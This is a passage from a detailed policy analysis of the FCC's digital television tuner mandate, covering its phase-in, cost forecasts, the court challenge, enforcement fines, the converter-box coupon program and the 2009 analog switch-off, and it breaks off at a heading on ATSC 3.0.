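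Much of the test was still undefined in late 2002, according to GAO's *Additional Federal Efforts Could Help Advance Digital Television Transition* (2002). The FCC had not decided what a "market" was, how to find out which homes had tuners, or whether to count cable subscribers who lacked the equipment to watch the digital channels. More than two-thirds of households had cable, so if cable systems had carried every local digital station and all their subscribers had counted, many markets would have come close to the threshold with hardly any tuners.

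Cable companies did not want to use capacity on digital copies of programs they already carried in analog form. The FCC had tentatively concluded that it would be unconstitutional to make them carry both. Requiring tuners was slower, but the FCC believed the 1962 Act already let it require them.

### Why the FCC stopped waiting for the market

In 1997 the FCC declined to require digital tuners because it expected buyers to want them and manufacturers to supply them. By 2001 few people had one. Americans bought about 200,000 that year, 128,845 as separate boxes and 70,295 built into television sets, in a country with 105 million television households. They also bought more than 1.3 million "DTV-ready" sets, which could display digital pictures but needed an external tuner to receive digital broadcasts.

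The sales figures for DTV-ready sets fit two explanations. The FCC took the large number sold as a sign that people wanted digital television and that manufacturers were not giving them the means to receive it. The Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), which represented the manufacturers, said people were buying the sets to watch DVDs and satellite channels, and that demand for broadcast tuners was low because there was little to watch with them.

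The FCC compared the situation to the UHF deadlock, but the comparison was only partly right because the government had already ordered the stations to broadcast digitally. All commercial stations were supposed to be doing so by May 2002, and GAO found that about 43 percent of full-power ones were by October. Too few programs were good enough to make people buy a tuner.

The planned end of analog broadcasting gave the FCC another reason to act, one that had not existed in 1962. A VHF-only set bought in 1963 could receive VHF stations for as long as it worked, but an analog set bought in 2002 would lose all broadcast reception when analog broadcasting ended, unless its owner bought a converter. FCC chairman Michael Powell said that people were buying 25 million analog sets a year, "blissfully unaware that their new sets come with a government-mandated expiration date". He was probably right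 that buyers were unaware, since 40 percent of respondents in GAO's telephone survey of 1,000 households had never heard of the change to digital broadcasting.

Powell first asked for voluntary action. In April 2002 the FCC's *Digital Television Plan* (2002) called on the main networks to offer high-definition or other new digital programming for half of prime time, and on large cable systems to carry up to five such services at no charge. It also called on manufacturers to add digital tuners on a timetable starting with the largest sets. According to TWICE, Powell later complained that the manufacturers' industry was the only one that had not responded.

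The CEA made a counteroffer in July. Its members would put digital tuners in cable-compatible sets within 18 months of a national "plug-and-play" standard, which would let a television connect to any digital cable system without a separate box (Widescreen Review's *CEA Offers Positive, Pro-Consumer Response To FCC Chairman Powell's Voluntary DTV Proposal* (2002)). The offer therefore depended on an agreement with the cable industry. The two industries had settled the basic technical standards in February 2000 but had still not agreed on the details. Senior members of the House and Senate commerce committees were pressing Powell to speed up the transition. On August 8, 2002, the FCC voted 3-1 to make tuners compulsory.

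Broadcasters had told the FCC that no single manufacturer would put digital tuners in most of its sets, for fear of a "competitive cost disadvantage" against rivals that left them out. In a May 2003 brief to the appeals court, quoted in TV Tech's *Broadcasters Enter Digital Tuner Case*, they added that the tuners would become cheap only if the industry made them in very large numbers, and that manufacturers had "no assurance that competing manufacturers will take the same step". A company that moved first would therefore pay the high early price, while its orders helped lower the cost for competitors that waited.

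Two manufacturers said they were willing to add tuners in stages, and Powell cited them as proof that the burden was reasonable. But neither offered to act alone. Thomson, which sold more than four million televisions a year in the United States, supported a voluntary plan covering all new sets. TWICE pointed out that Zenith owned a patent on the tuners and would collect royalties from its competitors.

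### Large sets first

The original schedule, parts of which the FCC later brought forward, set these dates:

| Equipment | Half of a company's units | All units |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of 36 inches and above | July 1, 2004 | July 1, 2005 |
| Sets of 25 to 35 inches | July 1, 2005 | July 1, 2006 |
| Sets of 13 to 24 inches | – | July 1, 2007 |
| Video recorders and similar devices with a television tuner | – | July 1, 2007 |

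The dates for televisions were about six months later than those in Powell's voluntary plan. July was when manufacturers traditionally introduced new models.

The FCC began with the largest sets because a digital tuner then added about $200 to the price of a set of any size. That was about 7 percent of the price of a $3,000 wide-screen television. According to the CEA, a tuner would have raised the price of most 21- to 27-inch sets by 67 to 85 percent, and doubled or tripled the price of sets of 20 inches or less, which made up 40 percent of sales. Large sets were also the smallest part of the market, and their prices were already falling by $100 to $800 a year, so buyers might not notice the extra cost. The FCC expected manufacturers to learn how to make tuners cheaply for these sets before they had to put them in small ones.

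The percentages applied to the number of sets a company produced, not the number of models it offered, so a company could not comply by putting tuners in half its models and selling very few of those. A company could also count a digital monitor and a separate tuner box as one compliant set if it sold them together at a single price.

Because of this gradual start, the rule could do little to help meet the 2006 target. Small sets did not need a tuner until six months after analog broadcasting was supposed to end. Americans already owned about 250 million televisions, nearly all of them analog, and a set lasted about ten years. GAO concluded that even with the rule, the country was unlikely to reach 85 percent by the end of 2006 or for several years afterward.

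### What would a tuner cost?

Nearly everyone agreed that a digital tuner would add roughly $200 to the price of a set at first, with estimates running from $169 to $250. They disagreed about how far that figure would fall:

| Source | Initial extra cost per set | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little, consultants for broadcasters | $169 to $180 | About $16 by 2006 |
| Zenith | – | About the same as an analog tuner |
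| Motorola | About $200 | About $50 by 2006 |
| Thomson | About $250 to the manufacturer | About $75 to the buyer by 2007–2008 |
| CEA | $200 | No fall "for the foreseeable future" |

With sales of 25 million sets a year, a $200 tuner in every set would cost buyers $5 billion annually. This is roughly what Gary Shapiro, the CEA's president, meant by a "multibillion dollar annual TV tax". At $50 to $75 per tuner, the total would be $1.25 billion to $1.9 billion, and at $16 it would be $400 million.

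Several of these companies had an interest in the outcome. Zenith expected royalties, and Motorola was developing a digital tuner module to sell to set makers. Motorola's $50 forecast also assumed that a large share of all sets would include digital tuners. Thomson's estimate is the most convincing, because Thomson had opposed a compulsory rule and had no reason to make tuners look cheap. The CEA's forecast was the hardest to believe, because it depended on the price of a new electronic component staying the same while production rose from thousands to millions.

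Powell argued that built-in tuners would save money because the CEA's alternative, a separate box, cost about $500. This comparison was misleading because every buyer would pay for a built-in tuner, but only people who used an antenna would need a box. About 81 million of the country's 267 million sets, or 30 percent, relied entirely on antennas. At 2002 prices, tuners in 100 new sets would have cost $20,000, while boxes for 30 of them would have cost $15,000.

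The forecasts for later years made the rule look better. Arthur D. Little expected a converter box to cost $218 by 2006 if the FCC did nothing, so 30 boxes would cost about $6,500. Built-in tuners for 100 sets would cost about the same, $5,000 to $7,500, at the manufacturers' prices of $50 to $75 each, but only $1,600 at the consultants' price of $16. The economic case for the rule therefore depended heavily on whether mass production would push the price well below $50.

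### The Arthur D. Little model

The broadcast industry hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to estimate how quickly digital reception would spread and what it would cost. The firm compared leaving the matter to the market with two possible mandates. One required a digital tuner in every set sold after January 1, 2004. The other started with expensive sets and extended to all new sets in 2006.

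| Policy | Penetration by 2006 | Extra price of a digital set by 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 8.5% | $35 to $38 |
| All new sets from 2004 | 75.5% | $14 to $15 |
| Phased requirement | 65% | $15 to $16 |

The consultants expected penetration to reach 85 percent in 2007 under either requirement. They assumed that people would adopt digital television at the same rate as they had adopted color.

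In this model, the extra cost of a tuner fell from at least $169 to less than $40 without any requirement, and a requirement lowered it by only about another $20. A requirement mainly increased the number of people with tuners, because those who would not have chosen one got one with their next television.

The penetration figures look too high. If they refer to households, as the legal test did, 75.5 percent was about 80 million homes. GAO put sales at more than 25 million sets a year, and at 28 million in 2001, so manufacturers would have sold 75 to 84 million sets from 2004 through 2006. Nearly every set would have had to go to a home without a digital tuner, but the average home had 2.5 televisions and many families would buy more than one new set. Converter boxes could have supplied some of the remaining homes, but they cost about $195 each and were unlikely to sell in the tens of millions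 so quickly.

The CEA submitted a critique by another consulting firm, Analysis Group/Economics, which argued that Arthur D. Little had underestimated the cost of fitting a tuner and ignored the sales that manufacturers would lose when prices rose. The firm also objected that the model let manufacturers benefit immediately from increases in annual production of as much as 25-fold. The FCC conceded that the study might have methodological shortcomings but said that the manufacturers' own forecasts gave it confidence in the rule. The schedule it adopted was also slower than the phased version in the model, so even the 65 percent forecast did not apply to it.

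### Commissioner Martin's dissent

Kevin Martin, the only commissioner to vote against the order, thought that its costs exceeded its benefits. Everyone who bought a television would pay for the tuner, but he saw a real benefit only for the roughly 15 percent of consumers who did not get their broadcast channels from cable or satellite.

This understated the number of people who used antennas. Of the 81 million sets without cable or satellite, 34.5 million were in homes that subscribed to one of those services but had not connected every television. Those second and third sets would also lose reception when analog broadcasting ended.

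Martin's proposed alternative was stronger. He understood that manufacturers could build a tuner for both broadcast and cable signals for about the same price as one for broadcast alone. If the FCC made the cable industry adopt a single standard, the tuner would also be useful to the 70 percent of consumers who had cable, and many could stop renting a cable box. GAO favored the idea and recommended that the FCC study its costs and benefits, but warned that the slot for a cable security card might add to the price.

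The majority answered that progress on broadcast tuners did not have to wait for an agreement on cable. But the FCC soon moved toward Martin's position. In September 2003 it announced plug-and-play rules requiring any set labeled "Digital Cable Ready" to also include a broadcast tuner.

### No minimum standard for digital reception

The order included no performance standards for the digital tuners it required. Television sets needed only to provide "useable picture and sound commensurate with their video and audio capabilities". They did not have to show high-definition pictures in high definition, which helped keep down the cost of small sets.

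The FCC had planned the digital channels on the assumption that receivers would meet certain performance levels, including a noise figure of 7 dB on UHF. Broadcasters also asked it to make those levels compulsory if manufacturers did not promptly set standards of their own. Otherwise, they said, the FCC's coverage maps would show service that many viewers could not get. The CEA replied that a minimum standard would in practice become a maximum, because manufacturers would have no reason to exceed it. The broadcasters pointed out that analog UHF tuners had kept improving well past the FCC's first noise limit, and the history of those tuners supports them.

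The FCC still refused. It said competition would produce adequate receivers, and that a household close to a transmitter did not need to pay for the same performance as one at the edge of the coverage area. It relied on its own field tests in Washington, D.C., where the newest digital receivers worked without impairment at 97 percent of locations when the antenna was 30 feet high, and at 85 percent when it was 7 feet high. An analog set at the same locations gave an acceptable picture at 66 percent and 27 percent, respectively.

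These results were good, but they came from one metropolitan area, and the tests did not specifically measure how well receivers coped with stations on nearby channels. The engineering consultant Mark Schubin raised a more basic objection in TV Tech's *Final Thought*. A weak analog signal gives a snowy picture that people can still watch, but digital reception has a "cliff effect", so a signal slightly too weak may produce no picture. Schubin expected manufacturers to have little interest in fitting good tuners that most of their customers would never use.

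The FCC would have had some legal difficulty setting strict standards, because the 1980 noise-figure decision limited it to what existing technology could achieve. But it could reasonably have started with the levels it had assumed in its own channel plan. It refused to set even a modest minimum, and so risked failing the viewers the rule was supposed to help.

### Did the 1962 Act cover digital television?

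On October 11, 2002, the day the Federal Register (2002) published the order, the CEA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn it. A three-judge panel ruled for the FCC a year later, in an opinion by Judge Roberts.

The CEA's main argument was that the 1962 Act gave the FCC power only to make UHF reception comparable with VHF. The Act's wording weakened this argument, because it covers "all frequencies" and does not mention UHF, VHF or analog signals. The CEA admitted in its brief that the Act appeared "on its face" to allow whatever was necessary for sets to receive all broadcasts. It complained that the FCC was relying on a literal reading, but Roberts called that complaint "not the most damning criticism when it comes to statutory interpretation".

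The CEA relied instead on the 1962 committee reports, which discussed only UHF. Roberts agreed that UHF had been Congress's immediate concern. But Congress could easily have limited the law to UHF, and he took its broader wording as a sign that it meant the law to apply more broadly. The CEA also pointed out that Congress had recently considered requiring digital tuners and had not done so. Roberts gave this little weight because Congress might have failed to act for several reasons, including a belief that the FCC already had the power to require them.

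Nor did the 1980 decision help the CEA, because the court had not considered in that case whether the Act stopped at analog broadcasting.

The CEA had argued to the FCC in July 2002 that analog sets could already tune to every frequency, because digital stations used the same VHF and UHF channels as analog ones. The sets could not, however, turn a digital signal into a picture. The FCC called the CEA's reading absurd, and it fits poorly with the word "adequately", since a set that shows no picture is hardly receiving the station adequately.

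### Need, burden and cost

In its other three arguments, the CEA claimed that the order was unreasonable even if the Act allowed it. On these points, the court would overturn the order only if the FCC had ignored a relevant factor or made an obvious error of judgment.

The CEA first argued that there was no problem to solve, because shops already sold 17 models of digital tuner box and 23 televisions with a digital tuner. Roberts answered that the problem was "the reluctance of the public to buy" them. Only about 0.2 percent of households had gained digital broadcast reception in 2001, and cable and satellite systems were carrying few digital stations. "The Commission is not crying wolf," he wrote. His answer defeated the CEA's argument, but it also showed that the rule was meant to put tuners in the homes of people who had decided not to buy them.

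The CEA then argued that it was irrational to make the 85 percent of households with cable or satellite pay for a broadcast tuner. In its petition, quoted in TV Tech's *CEA asks court to halt FCC DTV tuner mandate*, it said the "vast majority" of consumers would not use one to receive digital programs. Roberts replied that the 1962 Act had always allowed the FCC to make people pay for features they did not want. Congress had ordered the end of analog broadcasting whether or not buyers were ready, and the FCC could spread the cost of tuners over all buyers to lower the price for those who needed one.

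He also thought that subscribers would benefit. A digital tuner might be their only way to watch many digital stations during the transition, and cable systems would probably carry more digital programs once more homes could receive them. These benefits were less certain, because a subscriber would have to connect an antenna to use the tuner. GAO had noticed that a cable household with a new television would count toward the 85 percent threshold even if it never used the tuner, so a market could lose its analog broadcasts even if most people with digital tuners did not use them.

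The CEA came closest to winning on cost. It argued that the FCC had declared widely differing estimates "within an acceptable range" without any analysis of its own. Roberts largely agreed, calling the FCC's treatment of the estimates "hardly a model of thorough consideration", but he still upheld it. The FCC had good reason to reject the CEA's forecast that prices would not fall, since it had long seen electronics prices drop, and it had also discounted the $16 estimate. The remaining estimates for 2007 were $50 to $75. The CEA had not offered evidence for its own $200 figure or shown that the companies behind the lower estimates were biased.

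Roberts attributed the $50 to $75 range to three manufacturers, but the FCC's order gives figures in that range from only two, Motorola and Thomson. Zenith predicted almost no extra cost. The CEA could have questioned the motives of Zenith and Motorola but apparently did not. Even if it had, it would still have had to explain the estimate from Thomson, which was on the CEA's side of the case.

Neither the FCC nor the court compared the rule's cost with its benefits in dollars. The main benefits were an earlier end to analog broadcasting and the return of the frequencies, but the FCC did not estimate how much sooner these would happen under the rule or what the frequencies were worth. The court accepted the FCC's judgment that the cost was acceptable without requiring either estimate.

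### The ruling after the end of *Chevron*

Roberts applied *Chevron*'s two steps to the question of authority, holding first that Congress had not ruled out the FCC's reading and then that the reading was reasonable.

Roberts later wrote, as chief justice, the Supreme Court's opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*. But the Court said that it was not calling earlier *Chevron* decisions into question. According to the American Constitution Society's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, the holdings of those decisions therefore remain in place. That would include the 2003 ruling on digital tuners.

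A court that considered the same question without deferring to the FCC would probably reach the same answer. Roberts never formally held that the FCC's reading was the best one, because *Chevron* did not require him to, but nearly all of his reasons came from the text, which he described as clear. He spent only a few sentences on deference. The Sanyo ruling is more vulnerable because it depended on *Chevron*.

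Roberts deferred much more on the need for the rule and on its cost, accepting the FCC's price predictions and its weighing of costs and benefits despite his doubts about its analysis. *Loper Bright* did not abolish that kind of deference, which did not come from *Chevron*. Where Congress has given an agency power to make a decision, courts still check that the agency has stayed within that power and engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*.

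The manufacturers' association, now called the Consumer Technology Association, made a different argument in January 2026 against a proposed requirement for the next generation of tuners. It told the FCC that so sweeping a rule was "ultimately a major question for Congress to decide", according to NewscastStudio's *CTA urges FCC to reject ATSC 3.0 tuner mandate in new filing* (2026). This is a separate doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The wording of the 1962 Act would help the FCC here too, because it expressly mentions requirements for television sets. But in 2002 the FCC was also working to meet a deadline that Congress had set for ending analog broadcasts, and Roberts relied on that deadline to explain why the FCC could make unwilling buyers pay.

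## From the 2004 phase-in to the end of analog broadcasting

The digital tuner requirement began in July 2004 with half of each company's largest sets and covered every new television from March 2007. Congress dealt separately with the analog sets people already owned, by setting a date for the end of analog broadcasting and paying most of the price of about 35 million converter boxes.

### Half the sets in a size class

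In November 2004 the CEA and a retailers' association asked the FCC to drop the next step in the schedule, which required digital tuners in half of each company's mid-size sets (25 to 35 inches) from July 2005. They offered instead to put tuners in all such sets by March 1, 2006, four months ahead of schedule.

In comments summarized in the FCC's *Requirements for Digital Television Receiving Capability* (2005), Panasonic, Philips and Sharp said that most shoppers had cable or satellite and so bought the cheaper sets without digital tuners. The companies said that retailers, whom the rule did not bind, ordered those sets because they sold, and also because retailers expected them to become scarce under the requirement that half of covered sets include digital tuners.

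Manufacturers could not solve this problem just by building more digital sets, because shops had to order them. Suppose shops ordered 80,000 analog-only sets from a company and 20,000 with digital tuners. The company could ship only as many analog-only sets as digital ones, so it had to turn away 60,000 orders or cut the price of its digital sets until shops took more. Because the requirement covered only half of a company's sets, its digital models had to compete with its own cheaper analog-only ones, which a requirement for every set would have taken off the market.

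Broadcasters replied that requiring digital tuners in half of mid-size sets was better than requiring them in none. Manufacturers were still selling about 20 million analog sets a year, and 40 percent of all television sales came in the holiday season. Without the requirement, a whole holiday season would pass before any mid-size set had to have a digital tuner, and people who bought analog sets that winter would probably not buy again for years. The retailers said that some digital sets would be on sale anyway, but that they would make up less than half of the market.

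In June 2005 the FCC kept the requirement that half of mid-size sets have digital tuners and adopted March 2006 as the deadline for all of them. It conceded that partial requirements "may have caused some confusion in the market", but it used the industry's own evidence against the petition. It reasoned that if shoppers avoided digital tuners when they had a choice, many fewer digital sets would sell that winter without the 50 percent requirement. The FCC was probably right about sales in the eight months before the deadline, though the companies were right that the rule worked badly in shops.

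### Small and portable sets

The FCC then turned to sets under 25 inches, which made up 13.1 million of the 30.6 million sold in 2004. It wanted all of them to have tuners by the end of 2006, but manufacturers said most companies could not do that before March 2007. Small sets needed a different tuner unit from large ones, and companies were redesigning them with flat screens at the same time. The FCC chose March 1, 2007, because it feared that an earlier date would lead companies to sell poor products, stop making small sets or remove the tuners altogether, according to the Federal Register summary of the November 2005 order. TWICE reported that the CEA welcomed the certainty.

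The 2002 order had exempted sets under 13 inches. The FCC now included them because they were typically battery-powered portables, often with no socket for an external tuner, and would be nearly useless once analog broadcasting ended. People also relied on them for news in emergencies. The FCC mistakenly left the old exemption in its written rules until the end of 2007, as it admitted in a footnote to *In the Matter of Precor Incorporated* (2008).

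| Equipment | Original date for all units | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of 36 inches and above | July 1, 2005 | July 1, 2005 |
| Sets of 25 to 35 inches | July 1, 2006 | March 1, 2006 |
| Sets of 13 to 24 inches | July 1, 2007 | March 1, 2007 |
| Sets under 13 inches | Exempt | March 1, 2007 |
| Recorders and similar devices | July 1, 2007 | March 1, 2007 |

At the 2004 rate of sales, moving up the date for small sets by four months kept at most about 4.4 million analog-only sets off the market. The actual number was probably lower, since those months fell outside the holiday season. Americans already had hundreds of millions of analog sets in use.

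### Fines for missing tuners

Enforcement began with importers, who had to declare to Customs that their equipment met the FCC's conditions. Customs passed the data to the FCC. In January 2007 these records led the FCC to Syntax-Brillian, which was apparently importing mid-size sets without digital tuners, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Syntax-Brillian Corporation* (2008). The cases against Regent, Precor and Hauppauge began with complaints. The FCC then demanded import and shipping records from each company, and these provided much of the evidence.

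On May 30, 2007, nearly three years after the first deadline, the FCC proposed its first fines for violating the digital tuner rules. It usually based fines for unlawful equipment on the number of models, but here it used the number of individual sets. The proposed fines were $50 each for the first 1,000 sets and $75 each for the next 1,500, rising in further steps to $250 for each set beyond 50,000. In *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein*, Adelstein said he hoped the scale would deter others.

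| Company | Product | Proposed fine | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent | Television sets | $63,650 | Paid |
| Syntax-Brillian | Television sets | $2,899,575 | FCC ordered payment of $1,266,100 |
| Precor | Gym screens | $357,900 | Notice of proposed fine, April 2008 |
| Hannspree | Television sets | $12,450 | Case still before the FCC in 2012 |
| Hauppauge | Computer tuner boards | $175,000 | Settlement |

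TV Technology's *Commission finds apparent violation of DTV tuner requirement* reported that Regent had imported and shipped 2,179 sets. On the FCC's scale, a fine of $63,650 corresponds to only 1,182 sets, because the FCC could not fine companies for violations more than a year old. The FCC's *In the Matter of Hauppauge Computer Works, Inc* (2009) treated tuner boards as a less serious matter than complete sets, because people were less likely to use the boards as their main television. Hauppauge had already paid a separate $11,000 fine for failing to answer the FCC's questions fully.

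Syntax-Brillian reported shipping about 44,000 sets without digital tuners after the deadlines, but the one-year limit excluded most of them. The FCC reduced its proposed fine because it decided to treat importing a set and then shipping it to another state as one violation, and because it dropped 3,370 sets that the company now said had never crossed a state line. Excluding these in-state sales saved Syntax-Brillian $505,500 on the FCC's scale.

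The final fine came to about $110 for each of the 11,524 sets that counted toward it, but about $29 for each of the 44,000 shipped. If a tuner would have cost Syntax-Brillian $50 to $80, as RCA's manufacturer had estimated in early 2006, the company may have saved more by leaving out the tuners than it owed in fines. The scale of fines was high enough to deter a company that expected the FCC to catch it quickly, but the FCC was slow to act.

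Syntax-Brillian also complained that most of its violations fell between March and July 2006, after the FCC had moved the deadline up from July to March. The FCC answered that both companies that merged to form Syntax-Brillian had notice of the new date and had not objected in time.

The FCC's *DTV Tuner Enforcement Actions* lists cases against nine companies up to April 2009. Three of them, ViewSonic, Sling Media and the RCA manufacturer TTE, settled on the same day in September 2008. Sony, Samsung, Panasonic, Sharp and Philips are not on the list. Most of the market therefore probably complied, although the list omits any violations the FCC missed.

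### Warnings on old stock

Retailers could keep selling the analog-only sets they already had. In 2005 the FCC had only encouraged companies to label these sets. In May 2007 it required retailers to give notice of the switch-off date at the point of sale, because it had concluded that voluntary efforts were not informing buyers adequately.

In April 2008 the FCC proposed fines totaling $3,928,000 for missing labels, according to TV Technology's *FCC Issues $6 Million in DTV Fines*:

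| Retailer | Proposed fine |
|---|---|
| Sears and Kmart | $1,096,000 |
| Wal-Mart and Sam's | $992,000 |
| Circuit City | $712,000 |
| Fry's Electronics | $384,000 |
| Target | $296,000 |
| Best Buy | $280,000 |
| CompUSA | $168,000 |

All these amounts are multiples of $8,000, the base fine for each unlabeled model or device. The total corresponds to 491 of them.

Best Buy said it was "extremely disappointed" because the issue was no longer relevant to its stores. 6abc's *FCC gives fines for digital TV violations* reported that the company had voluntarily removed all analog-only products on October 1, 2007. But the FCC's case concerned June of that year. TV Technology's *Best Buy ‘Extremely Disappointed’ in FCC DTV Fines* reported that FCC staff cited Best Buy stores from May 31 to June 11, then found violations in 18 stores on June 12.

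Syntax-Brillian thought its fine was unfairly large because retailers had, in its view, done something worse by misleading customers. The FCC disagreed, because a manufacturer that broke the tuner rule added new analog sets to the market, while the labeling rule only required retailers to inform buyers about sets already there. Yet the FCC fined companies $8,000 for a missing label and at most $250 for a missing tuner. The difference makes some sense, since one unlabeled display in a shop could mislead many customers.

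### What the tuners cost

The extra cost of a digital tuner soon fell below $200, where the CEA had expected it to stay. By May 2005 the chip company Zoran was telling the FCC that the extra cost was $80 to $100 and would drop below $70 by the winter of 2006. Broadcasters pointed out that RCA had announced a 27-inch digital set for less than $300.

Converter box prices give a rough upper limit on the cost of adding digital reception to a small television in 2008. NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010), a report by the Commerce Department agency that ran the coupon program, says basic boxes sold for $40 to $70. Each box contained a digital tuner and decoder, but also a case and a power supply, which a television already had, so building the same reception into a small set should have cost less. Box prices are a weaker guide to the cost for high-definition sets, which needed a more powerful decoder.

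Judging by these figures, Motorola and Thomson were about right in forecasting that a tuner would cost $50 to $75 from 2006 to 2008. The broadcasters' consultants were much too optimistic in forecasting $16 by 2006, though the cost was only about $10 a decade later.

The low price of converter boxes weakens the FCC's argument that built-in tuners would save people money. In 2002, 30 of every 100 sets relied on an antenna. At 2008 prices of $40 to $70 each, boxes for those 30 sets would have cost $1,200 to $2,100, while tuners in 100 new sets would have cost $5,000 at $50 each. To be cheaper than the boxes, the tuners would have had to cost less than about $12 to $21 each. But without the tuner rule, boxes might have cost more, because manufacturers would have made far fewer digital tuners and decoders.

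### Reception tests

Converter boxes bought with federal coupons had to pass laboratory tests of sensitivity and resistance to interference, though televisions did not. NTIA set the minimum standards, based largely on joint advice from broadcasters and the CEA. The CEA had opposed such standards for televisions, but the box standards were easier for the industry to accept because a company could ignore them if it sold its boxes without coupons.

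Manufacturers tested their own boxes and sent samples to the FCC's laboratory, which ran about 300 tests on each model. NTIA certified more than 190 models. It later had retail boxes tested to check that mass production had not lowered their quality, and all passed.

NTIA described its reception standards as state-of-the-art, and companies met them with certified boxes that cost $70 or less. This is good evidence that the FCC could have set at least a modest standard for televisions by 2008 without making them much more expensive. But it does not show how well televisions worked, because their makers did not have to meet the same standards, even for sets that cost ten times as much as a $50 certified box.

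### The fixed date and the coupons

Under the 15 percent exception in the 1997 law, households that delayed preparing for digital television helped keep analog television on the air. Congress removed this incentive to wait in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which President Bush signed in February 2006. The law set a deadline of February 17, 2009, and allocated up to $1.5 billion for converter boxes (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

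NTIA's *Rules to Implement and Administer a Coupon Program for Digital-to-Analog Converter Boxes* (2007) set out a program under which a household could request two coupons worth $40 each. NTIA first proposed to limit coupons to homes that relied on antennas, but it had no way to identify them. The CEA had estimated in 2005 that 11 million households were unprepared, while GAO put the number closer to 21 million. NTIA therefore opened the first $890 million to everyone and reserved another $450 million for households that said they had no cable or satellite service.

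Nobody was selling a suitable cheap converter box when Congress passed the law. NTIA certified the first one in September 2007, and boxes reached shops in February 2008. NTIA had been taking coupon requests since January 1, but it waited until February 17 to mail the first coupons because each expired after 90 days. GAO staff visited 132 randomly chosen shops in 12 cities that year. In most of them, employees knew when analog broadcasting would end and could explain how to apply for a coupon.

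Many households waited until the last months to request coupons. They requested more than 12.2 million in November and December 2008, and by mid-January the program had a waiting list of 2.1 million. TV Technology's *NTIA statistics reveal status of DTV converter coupon program* reported that the government had committed $1.31 billion but had paid out only $757 million. Much of the difference was reserved for 11 million coupons that people had received but not used, and NTIA could not promise that money to anyone else until those coupons expired.

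### The delay to June 2009

In January 2009 the ratings company Nielsen reported that about 6.5 million households were still not ready. At President Obama's urging, Congress moved the deadline to June 12, gave people until July 31 to request coupons, and let NTIA replace coupons that had expired unused. It also provided another $650 million, which NTIA used partly to clear a backlog of more than four million requests.

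Demand eventually exceeded the original budget slightly. The first $1.34 billion set aside for coupons would have covered 33.5 million, and people had redeemed 33,578,000 by July 22, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Government Exceeds Original Converter Box Coupon Funding Limit*. The January shortage was mainly a timing problem, caused by coupons that people held but had not used.

NTIA approved requests from 34.8 million households and issued 64.1 million coupons for converter boxes. People redeemed almost 35 million of them, worth about $1.4 billion. TV Technology's *DTV Converter Box Coupon Program Officially Ends* reported that about $455 million remained in November 2009. Since Congress had provided $2.15 billion in all, the program cost about $1.7 billion, including administration and publicity.

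NTIA's report gives Nielsen's estimates of how many households could not receive digital television at all. The figures below use its total of 114.5 million television households:

| Date | Unready households | Share of television households |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | About 7.8 million | 6.8% |
| January 2009 | About 6.5 million | 5.7% |
| June 12, 2009 | Up to 2.5 million | Up to 2.2% |
| October 2009 | About 0.6 million | 0.5% |

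About four million households became ready between January and the switch-off, and nearly two million more in the four months after it. Many of those four million would probably have acted soon after a February switch-off anyway. The delay mainly spared them a period without television and gave NTIA time to send coupons to those on the waiting list. NTIA received more than 380,000 calls on June 12, a record, but most stations did not get the flood of calls they had expected.

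### The value of the frequencies

The switch-off freed channels 52 to 69 for police and fire services and for wireless companies. The government had auctioned frequencies for $19 billion while analog stations were still on the air. NTIA said the auction, "not tax dollars", paid for the coupons. This was narrowly true, but Congress could have spent the money on something else.

The auction raised about eleven times what the coupon program cost, not counting the value of the frequencies reserved for police and fire departments.

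Set buyers also paid for the tuners. If sales continued at the 2004 rate, Americans bought roughly 70 million televisions between March 2007 and the switch-off. At $50 each, digital tuners for them would have cost $3.5 billion. Even with the coupons, this was far less than $19 billion. But the tuner rule deserves only part of the credit for that sum, because Congress could also have ended analog broadcasting by relying on cable, satellite and boxes. The rule's own benefit was that fewer people needed boxes and fewer viewers lost their broadcasts.

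### What made households ready

Nielsen estimated that only 14 million households relied on antennas at the beginning of 2008, according to NTIA. About 100 million others had cable or satellite service and could keep watching after analog broadcasting ended, whether or not their televisions had digital tuners.

Even among the 14 million households, the tuner rule had a limited effect on how many were ready. The CEA considered 60 percent of them potential buyers of converter boxes. Of the remaining 5.6 million or so, some presumably already had a digital set, while others planned to buy one or subscribe to cable. At that point the rule could have made at most about 5 percent of the country's television households ready. More would have bought digital sets over the next year and a half.

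The rule mattered more for individual sets. If none of the 70 million televisions sold after March 2007 had contained a digital tuner, and 30 percent had depended on an antenna, as in 2002, another 21 million sets would have needed converter boxes, well over half the number that people bought with coupons. That figure is probably too high, since falling prices and the approaching deadline would have led manufacturers to include tuners in many sets anyway. But in 2004 and 2005, when shoppers could still choose, most bought the cheaper set without a digital tuner. The rule probably made the most difference in those early years and, later, among the cheapest sets.

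NTIA called the fall in unready households a "direct result" of getting coupons to viewers and encouraging them to buy boxes. Its evidence is strongest for the last few million households, many of which had old sets that a rule on new sets could not help. But some of the money went to people who would not have lost television. Each household could get at most two coupons, so at least 17 million households must have used the almost 35 million redeemed. Since only about 14 million households relied on antennas, at least 3 million of those that used coupons probably had cable or satellite and wanted boxes for extra sets.

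The coupons also depended on the deadline to be effective. NTIA's partners told it that people were waiting until the end to request coupons, and that some had used them to buy boxes but never connected them. Those households had little reason to connect the boxes while their analog sets still worked without them.

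## Current disputes over next-generation television tuners and radios in cars

American broadcasters want to replace ATSC 1.0, the digital television standard covered by the tuner mandate of 2004 to 2007, with ATSC 3.0, which those tuners cannot receive. Their trade association has asked the FCC to require 3.0 tuners in new televisions and to end 1.0 broadcasts on fixed dates. By early December 2026 the FCC had done neither. Car radios are also in dispute, and a bill in Congress would require AM radio in every new car. The European Union has required digital reception in new car radios since December 2020.

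### Why a 1.0 set cannot receive 3.0

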